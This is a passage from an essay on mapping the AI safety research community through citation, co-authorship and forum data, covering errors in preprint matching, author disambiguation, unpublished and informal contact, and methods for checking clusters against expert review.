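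The obvious remedy is to match and merge the versions, but authors often don't record which preprint became which paper. In January 2023, 78% of arXiv's computer science preprints had no publication details. *PreprintResolver* (Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich, 2023) searched four databases for published versions of 1,000 such preprints, all at least a year old, and found them for 603. DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, supplied 511 of these, Semantic Scholar 487 and OpenAlex only 299, so a search of OpenAlex alone would have missed about half.

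Bloch and colleagues usually required the titles to be nearly identical. A looser rule finds papers that changed their titles but can also merge different works. Miura and Sakata matched a preprint to a journal article if both had the same first author and their titles had a Dice similarity above 0.3. This is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two titles. Geoffrey Irving was the first author of *AI Safety via Debate* and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, two works with different co-authors. Their titles share two words, so the similarity is

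2 × 2 / (4 + 5) = 0.44,

and the rule would merge them. The merged record would link Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the second, to Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the first. These three were colleagues at OpenAI, so a link between them would not be far wrong. For authors who had never met, the same mistake could join two separate groups. Miura and Sakata were measuring how often journals cite preprints, and a few wrong matches matter much less for that than for a map of people.

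The same rule would only partly reassemble *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The introduction and conclusion in the forum sequence repeat the paper's main title and score 0.57 and 0.47. The titles of the three posts between them, including *Deceptive Alignment*, share no whole words with the paper's title and score 0, so the work would still appear as four separate works after merging.

Semantic Scholar uses more information. Kinney and colleagues explain that it first groups papers with similar titles, and a trained model then compares their abstracts, authors and publication venues. This should keep Irving's two papers apart. But a paper that gets a completely new title may not be grouped with its earlier version, and the model would then never compare the two.

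### Papers too new to find

New groups are especially easy to miss. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares the research preferences of language models with those of people, could find a paper for its collection if an index had assigned it to the subject or if another paper in the collection cited it. All the indexes were slow to add recent preprints, and a few papers had no usable reference list, so a preprint that nobody had cited yet could be missing.

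If four fellows on a MATS programme finish their first paper together in August 2026, a map made in September may not contain it. Even if it does, the paper will have no citations yet, and if the index also lacks its references, no algorithm can place it by citation. The authors' names would still connect them to each other, and through their mentor to the rest of the network. Co-authorship is therefore likely to be more useful than citation for finding the newest groups.

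### One person or several

Even with every paper in the index, a program still has to match names to people. Borrego and Urbano found the economist Claudia Goldin's publications spread across three OpenAlex profiles. The same could easily happen to Jan Kirchner, who is "Jan H. Kirchner" on the 2022 alignment study and "Jan Hendrik Kirchner" on later work at OpenAI. If he had two profiles, he would no longer link his earlier co-authors to his later ones, and a group connected only through him would split.

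Shared names cause the opposite error. Culbert and colleagues found that OpenAlex had attached some author identifiers to more than 10,000 publications each, and noticed that some of these authors had Chinese names. Xiaowei Huang is at the centre of the co-authorship map by Azmi and colleagues, and other scientists probably have the same name. If an index combined their papers under one author, the map would join groups with no real connection. OpenAlex (2026) called telling authors apart "the hardest problem in bibliometrics" when it announced a complete rewrite of its system for doing so in January 2026.

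Some authors on the forum use pseudonyms, including "Diffractor", one of the five most prolific authors in Kirchner's foundations cluster. If Diffractor also publishes papers under a legal name, a map will show one person as two people who never write together. Someone could try to identify Diffractor from their style or co-authors, but this would expose a researcher who has chosen privacy, and a more accurate map hardly justifies that.

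Job changes make affiliations unreliable too. Three of the alignment study's five authors gave personal email addresses, which don't show where they worked. Jahn (2025) reports in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* that OpenAlex has been losing information about authors' institutions, probably because publishers supply less of it, and partly because of technical problems during the rewrite.

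Wrong affiliations may be worse than missing ones. Borrego and Urbano looked up their own OpenAlex profiles and found 8 incorrect past institutions for one of them and 11 for the other. The Columbia students who studied 200 safety papers found that authors with several affiliations connected their network. If someone repeated that study with unchecked OpenAlex profiles, many of the people who seemed to connect institutions might never have moved between them.

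An index may also cut off a long list of authors. *Walden authorships* (Summers, 2025) gives the example of a work whose OpenAlex record went from 601 authors to 100 after the rewrite, which would reduce the number of co-author pairs from 180,300 to 4,950. Companies often credit hundreds of people on the paper that introduces a new model, so a safety team listed near the end could be left out. The lost links would matter less with Newman's weights, since each was already weak, but someone with no other papers would be missing entirely.

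### Work and contact that leave no public record

Some research never appears in public. In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who worked there, continued to publish theory, so a map of later publications would include them but not their colleagues on private projects. Researchers at AI companies may keep quiet about a safeguard because the details would help attackers, or about a training method because competitors would copy it.

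Withheld research can hide a group from a co-authorship map or make the wrong people look central. Suppose ten people at a company work closely together, but only two are allowed to publish. The map would show those two with their outside collaborators, and the team's leader may not appear. Comparing the company's staff list with its papers would reveal that people are missing, but not whom they work with.

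Informal contact is even harder to trace, although it distinguishes an invisible college from a topic. Price and Beaver could count memos because the NIH copied and mailed them all. Much of the equivalent contact now happens in private chat channels, comments on draft documents and conversations at shared offices. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI have provided desks for people from several organisations. Two researchers who eat lunch together every day at one of these offices may share no papers, references or employer.

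Kirchner and colleagues mention "semi-publicly shared manuscripts and notes" as another channel, and give Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when powerful AI might arrive as an example. Little of this exchange reaches an index. A reader may see such a draft months before the public does, send ten pages of comments and change its argument. The final version might name that reader only in the acknowledgements, or not at all.

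### Adding the forum to the map

The most direct remedy is to add forum posts to the network as nodes. The Alignment Research Dataset, which Kirchner and colleagues collected, makes this much easier. It contains the Alignment Forum posts behind their map, 28,252 posts from LessWrong, 479 from MIRI's website, and hundreds of newsletter summaries and transcripts of talks and interviews. The version they describe stops in June 2022, so someone would have to update it.

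Adding forum posts to the map would recover much of the missing theoretical work, but it would also give the forum too much influence. LessWrong posts outnumber Alignment Forum posts by 13 to 1, and many have nothing to do with AI. Kirchner's team used the LessWrong posts only as a comparison. A researcher who writes a short post each week would have 52 nodes a year, while a researcher who spent the year on a single paper would have one. People who rarely use the forum, including many academics and most researchers who work in other languages, would move to the edge of the map.

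A sequence of posts can create a false group when the posts link to one another. If each of the five posts in *Risks from Learned Optimization* links to the other four, all ten possible pairs are linked, and an algorithm would identify one paper in instalments as a perfect cluster. Merging each sequence into a single node would solve this, but some sequences run for years and cover several subjects.

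Copies of the same text need merging too. Kirchner and colleagues note that many blog posts and reports also appear on the Alignment Forum, whose own posts are on LessWrong as well. Each post's web address contains the same identifying code on both sites, so a program can match those copies reliably. A copy on a personal blog has no such code, so the program would have to compare the text.

Treating hyperlinks as citations would connect the posts to each other and to papers. But hyperlinks are easy to add, and people use them for definitions, jokes and news stories as well as for research they have built on. Many posts also link to the same few introductory essays. The method Jehn and colleagues used for famous books would help with this, since it gives a shared reference less weight when many documents cite it.

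OpenAlex drops references from papers to posts, so counting them requires a different approach. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a study of reference errors, extracted 9,281 references from the source files that authors uploaded for 50 arXiv survey papers. Someone could do the same for AI safety papers and count every reference to a forum or company site, which would supply the missing figures on how often researchers cite these sites. The method would work only for papers with source files, so it would leave out articles that exist only as web pages.

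Comments are better evidence of contact than citations are. If one researcher writes a long reply to another's post and the other answers, they have certainly communicated. The safest rule is to link only people who reply to each other. Linking everyone who comments on the same post would turn 40 commenters into 780 links, mostly between people who ignored each other. Even the stricter rule would overrepresent people who enjoy arguing in public and miss colleagues who discuss a draft before posting it.

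Kirchner and colleagues left out posts tagged "event", which people use to organise meetups. This makes sense for mapping research topics. But an announcement that names the organisers and the place may be more useful than a technical post for finding groups, as long as it counts as evidence about the organisers and not about everyone invited.

Acknowledgements record help that authorship leaves out. The 2022 study's five authors thank one person for help with code and three for feedback. Linking each author to each of these four would add 20 ties, and the three who gave feedback probably read a draft. But the authors also thank five people for cleaning up transcripts, work for which they hired contractors. One of the five is named only as "Hey". A program would need to distinguish paid help from scholarly advice. Authors may also thank a famous researcher for a single remark and leave out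 a friend who listened to the idea for a year.

Keeping these kinds of ties separate would be better than adding them into one score. Two people linked by comments, acknowledgements and a shared paper probably know each other, whereas 30 hyperlinks may only show that one of them reads the other's posts. None of these sources would reveal ties between people who talk only in private.

### Authors with AI agents

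AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make authorship a weaker record of who worked together. A project that once needed five people may now need one person and a team of agents, so a paper that would have produced ten co-author links produces none. The researcher may still discuss the project with the same four colleagues, but they may not be listed as authors if they no longer run experiments or write sections.

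Agents can also make a relationship look closer than it is. With Newman's weights, two people who coauthor 30 papers in a year would have a link ten times as strong as two who spend the year on three, even if agents did most of the work on the 30. If agents also choose the references, two papers may cite the same works because their authors used the same search tool. Bibliographic coupling would then link researchers who have never read each other's papers and have not read all the papers they cite.

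## Checking clusters against people who know the field

Publications are an incomplete record of who works with whom, so anyone who clusters them needs to compare the results with other evidence. Social scientists, journalists and AI safety researchers have all described groups in the field without using a clustering algorithm, but they disagree about how many there are.

### One community, seen from outside

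In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton argue that several overlapping communities have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from the study of existential risk and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The team examined four areas of activity that sustain the community: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

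This community is much larger and looser than an invisible college. The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence* and online debates about AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers in their spare time. This student shares the community's ideas but may never influence a research specialty or write a safety paper.

The team's starting point may have made the community look more unified than it is. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, Ahmed says the team began with the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. People who take money from one funder probably share its outlook more than safety researchers in general do. Ahmed also noticed that members had read the same few books, by Bostrom and the philosophers William MacAskill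 and Toby Ord, so shared references to these books would be poor evidence that researchers had been in contact with each other.

Ahmed is a critic of the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she describes AI safety as "a pretty niche set of ideas" that has captured policymakers' imaginations. A critic can notice things that members take for granted, but may overlook divisions that matter to them. A second study by members of the same team may help identify those divisions. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, described it as research in progress on the work practices of people in AI alignment.

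### Personal ties, surveys and histories

*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, has more evidence of personal contact. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of AI safety. The article reports that nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco area has close friends, colleagues and partners who work in the same office or at a leading AI company. Organisations have ties too. METR began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and has hired people from AI companies, grant-makers and a careers advice service. Grant-makers and careers advisers may never write a research paper, so a network of publications would leave out many of these ties.

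According to the same article, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum, and having a job in alignment is not enough. Someone could therefore compare clusters with the forum's member list, which records whose work other members respect.

Transformer also quotes a paper that criticises research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The critics write that most papers claiming to find such behaviour come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community. This is an unusually specific description of a possible invisible college. A co-authorship network could show whether the authors overlap, but someone would have to ask the researchers whether their community is tight-knit.

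Recent surveys have mostly asked about things other than research groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with safety research, and grouped them by job. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes the safety community had made. The interviewer asked them to give their own views and avoid deferring to others, which is a poor way to learn who influences them. *Studying People to Study AI* interviewed 17 experts from universities, companies and non-profits about studies with human participants.

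*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history posted on LessWrong in 2026, includes a table of 323 events since 2005, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and links each to one of 129 people or organisations. Anthropic has the most connections, but the author warns that the counts partly reflect search effort, which was much greater for recent years. The table can show when an organisation opened and who paid for it, but not whom its staff talk to. There seems to be no survey of AI safety researchers like Pepe's, which asked people at a sensor-network centre which colleagues they had met.

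### Two communities with one subject

Interpretability is probably the best test case for clustering, where participants have described two communities that study the same subject but have different social origins. Saphra and Wiegreffe tell their history in *Mechanistic?* (2024). The older community came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its members published at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and, from 2018, at the BlackboxNLP workshop.

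The other community began with Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Olah and others at OpenAI first used it in 2020 for their work on image models, and some of them later moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Many people joined them from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they thought understanding AI systems could reduce existential risk. MATS became an important way for people to enter this community.

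Until mid-2023, the mechanistic community shared most of its research on blogs, forums, Slack and Discord, or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed. When its members began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were ignoring earlier work and reinventing its methods.

Saphra and Wiegreffe counted a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors had entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and as NLP if they had close ties to ACL interpretability researchers. Sorting by method would have been unreliable. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classed activation patching (testing what a part of a model does by swapping in activity from another run) as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited with the technique as non-mechanistic.

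This is good evidence, although both authors took part in the field they describe and published their essay at BlackboxNLP. They discussed it with people on both sides, including Olah, Nanda and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives much the same history, perhaps because it drew on their essay. But it says academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic", while Saphra and Wiegreffe think NLP researchers increasingly use it to attract students and funding. Either way, a search for the word would not reliably separate the two communities.

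The mechanistic community of 2021 to 2023 had a shared problem, plenty of informal contact and members at several institutions. It also had an influential core at Anthropic, whose work often set the direction for everyone else. We don't know how many members knew of each other. Hundreds of people can join a Slack channel without most of them ever exchanging a message, so the invisible college may have been only part of the community.

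### What clustering would have to find

To recover the two communities, an algorithm would have to separate people who worked on the same thing. Each kind of network could do this in its own way:

| Network | Result that would recover the communities | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Papers on one technique fall into different clusters according to their authors' community | Each cluster covers one technique and mixes the communities |
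| Text | The same split, even between papers that describe similar methods | Clusters follow the subject, or changes in vocabulary |
| Co-authorship | Few clusters mix the communities, and clusters within a community have more links to each other than to the other side | One cluster for each laboratory, with no sign of the wider communities |

Citation clustering has a reasonable chance of separating mechanistic researchers from NLP researchers, because the NLP researchers complained that mechanistic papers did not cite them. However, the corpus would have to include the blogs and forums where most mechanistic work appeared. Direct citation or shared references would also work better than co-citation, which would link the two sides because Saphra and Wiegreffe's essay about the divide cites both.

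Text clustering is less promising. The two communities study similar subjects, so a method that sorts papers accurately by subject should group them together and fail this test. For example, both have tried to break a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, NLP researchers since at least 2018 and mechanistic researchers mostly since 2023. A text method might still separate them because their jargon differs. *Mechanist* (2026), which built a searchable database of mechanistic research, found that researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms.

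Co-authorship is probably the most direct route, but only with papers from before mid-2023, because the communities have since begun to write together. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) has 13 authors, including Belinkov and Samuel Marks of Anthropic.

Whoever runs the test must also assign each person to a community without looking at their co-authors. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas, quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, suspected that the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". If the community labels came from co-authorship, clusters of co-authors would match them automatically. MATS cohort lists, workshop programmes and CVs would be safer sources for the labels.

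Nobody seems to have published a test of clusters against the judgment of people who know the field. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) came close, with a citation network of about 185,000 papers and a survey of 138 NLP researchers. But it was designed to measure how much interpretability research had influenced the rest of NLP, and it built the network outwards from papers at two NLP conferences, so it probably missed much of the work posted on forums. *Mechanist* added research blogs that the indexes lack, but it sorted the literature by object of study, application and method rather than by research group. Its collection could be a good start for someone who added the authors' backgrounds.

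### Why expert review is harder here

Expert review of maps of science is usually inconclusive, according to a study by Jochen Gläser cited in *Changing topic bias in biomedical science maps by linking documents* (2024). Reviewing AI safety clusters also raises problems that the immunology reviewers, who rated clusters for thematic relatedness, mostly did not have.

Reviewers in AI safety will often be judging their own colleagues. Suppose a reviewer has worked with 50 of the field's roughly 600 technical researchers, and a cluster has 20 authors picked at random from the rest of the field. The chance that it includes at least one colleague is about 83%. The immunology network had 2.8 million authors, and the largest cluster whose authors the team studied had 1,628. If those 1,628 were picked at random, a reviewer with 50 colleagues would have only about a 3% chance of finding one among them.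 Real clusters are not random, and specialists will know more of the people in their own area. Still, AI safety researchers can rarely review clusters of strangers, which immunologists can do easily.

Colleagues who review the clusters may have reasons to prefer one answer. They might be reluctant to say that their own circle is closed to outsiders, or might want it recognised as a distinct school. They may also depend on a funder who will read the results.

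People who know a field well can find a reason for almost any arrangement of familiar names. Two Columbia students mapped the researchers who wrote 200 safety papers, posted the map on LessWrong, and asked readers whether it felt accurate. One reader thought it made sense for Anthropic to be near Oxford, because both have ties to effective altruism, and for Google DeepMind to be near Berkeley, because both are closer to traditional computer science. But the opposite arrangement would have made sense too, since DeepMind is based in London, not far from Oxford, and Anthropic is across the bay from Berkeley.

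The students chose their papers partly from LessWrong discussions, and LessWrong readers then checked the result. If the whole community overlooks a line of research, it could be missing from the corpus without the readers noticing.

Asking outsiders would not solve all of this. Ahmed and colleagues saw one coherent community, but Saphra and Wiegreffe saw a deep divide within just one of its subjects. Outsiders might therefore approve a cluster that merges two groups who barely speak to each other.

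### What only insiders know

The best argument for using insiders is that only they know about informal contact. An NLP researcher in 2022 could have judged whether two papers on language models shared a subject, but many NLP researchers had never heard of the Slack and Discord channels where mechanistic interpretability researchers talked. According to Transformer, when David Krueger, an AI professor, asked non-academic safety researchers why they did not publish in the usual places, they commonly answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

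Some collaboration also doesn't appear in author lists. *Communities and Patterns of Scientific collaboration* (2010) gives the example of team leaders who agree on a common research agenda. Their teams may exchange skills and adopt the same standards even if some members never write a paper together. An investigator could learn about the agreement only from someone involved.

This argument is convincing, but it supports asking insiders about their own contacts, not whether a map looks right. Researchers know better than anyone else who they talked to last month, but they have no such advantage in judging whether 20 other people form a group.

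Two people can disagree about whether they know each other. In Pepe's survey, both people replied in 2,354 pairs where at least one said they knew the other. In 976 of these pairs, or 41%, only one said so. Some people may have missed a name on the list of 388. Others may remember meeting a senior colleague who doesn't remember them. An investigator should therefore ask both people and report separately the pairs in which only one reports knowing the other.

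### A better review

A fairer review would ask separately whether researchers work on the same subject and whether they are in contact, since "related" can mean either. Reviewers should read titles and abstracts without the authors' names to judge whether the papers in a cluster share a subject. To measure contact, the investigator should show researchers a list of names without the papers and ask which of those people they discussed unfinished work with in the past year, and how often. Pepe deliberately left out people who knew each other only by email. That would be a mistake in AI safety, where two people may work together online for months before they meet.

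The question about how often people are in touch should come early. In Pepe's survey, 75 of the 191 people who replied stopped after choosing their acquaintances and never answered it. Many people would probably want a promise that the investigator would publish only totals, because a map of who talks to whom could embarrass them or help someone pressure them.

Reviewers should also see decoys, which are false clusters put together by the investigator. A random selection of papers would be too easy to spot, so a good decoy takes papers on one subject from several clusters and matches a real cluster in its years and approximate number of authors. If researchers report regular contact in 60 of 100 real clusters and 55 of 100 decoys, the algorithm has found little more than shared subjects. The immunology review had no decoys, so we can't tell how many decoys would have received the top rating.

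Each list of names should include some non-members, people who work on the same subject but whom the algorithm put elsewhere. Suppose an investigator asks about a cluster of 12 authors and 12 non-members. If 33 of the 66 pairs within the cluster are in contact (50%), and so are 65 of the 144 pairs that join a member to a non-member (45%), then the cluster's boundary has almost nothing to do with who talks to whom. Including non-members can also reveal a group that the algorithm has split, which reviewers who see one cluster at a time would probably miss.

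At least two people from different sectors should independently judge each cluster's subject. The two specialists who assessed clusters for Šubelj and colleagues made their judgments together, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed. Two reviewers from the same company might agree because they share blind spots, which is less likely with a company researcher and an academic.

*Studying People to Study AI* offers a partial model for recruiting people to check the clusters. Its team contacted conference attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position, then searched Google Scholar for authors in underrepresented areas. Of the 17 people they interviewed, 6 did technical research, 5 studied AI in its social setting, 4 worked on governance and 2 on ethical questions. The team acknowledges that those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested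 in the study's topic. A review of clusters would have the same problem if only people who liked maps of the field volunteered.

### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose they judge whether each of 100 clusters has one clear subject. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 30, so they agree on 70% of the clusters. Of the other 30, each reviewer says yes to 15 that the other rejects.

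Each reviewer has said yes to 55 clusters and no to 45. If they had answered at random but kept these proportions, they would both have said yes 0.55 × 0.55 of the time and both said no 0.45 × 0.45 of the time, for a total of 0.505. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 70% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa would be even lower if the reviewers approved nearly every cluster. If they both approved 65 of 100 clusters and both rejected only 5, they would still agree on 70%, but kappa would be just 0.06. This is another reason to include decoys, which give reviewers something to reject.

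People can agree more closely when they have clear instructions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a kappa of 0.79 for an audit that scored eight alignment papers against a list of good research practices. But people can probably agree more easily on what is written in a paper than on whether 20 papers share a subject. A high kappa also does not show that the reviewers are right, because they can make the same mistake.

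### Repeating the clustering

Before asking anyone to review the clusters, the investigator should check that they stay similar under reasonable changes to the data and settings, such as adding or removing forum posts, leaving out papers with very long author lists, or choosing a different resolution. *Multiplex coupling* found large differences even in a conventional literature, management research. When it ran its method twice with the same settings, agreement between the runs was 0.45 for keyword themes and 0.74 for clusters of cited works, where 1 means identical results. Themes based on keywords and themes based on titles and abstracts agreed at only 0.12, and the method could not show which were right.

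If a cluster appears in one run and not the next, asking its authors about their contacts would waste their time. But stability alone proves little. When Šubelj and colleagues randomly rewired 30% of the links in a citation network, one method returned almost the same clusters, because it had put most of the papers in a few enormous clusters that hardly changed whatever happened to the links.
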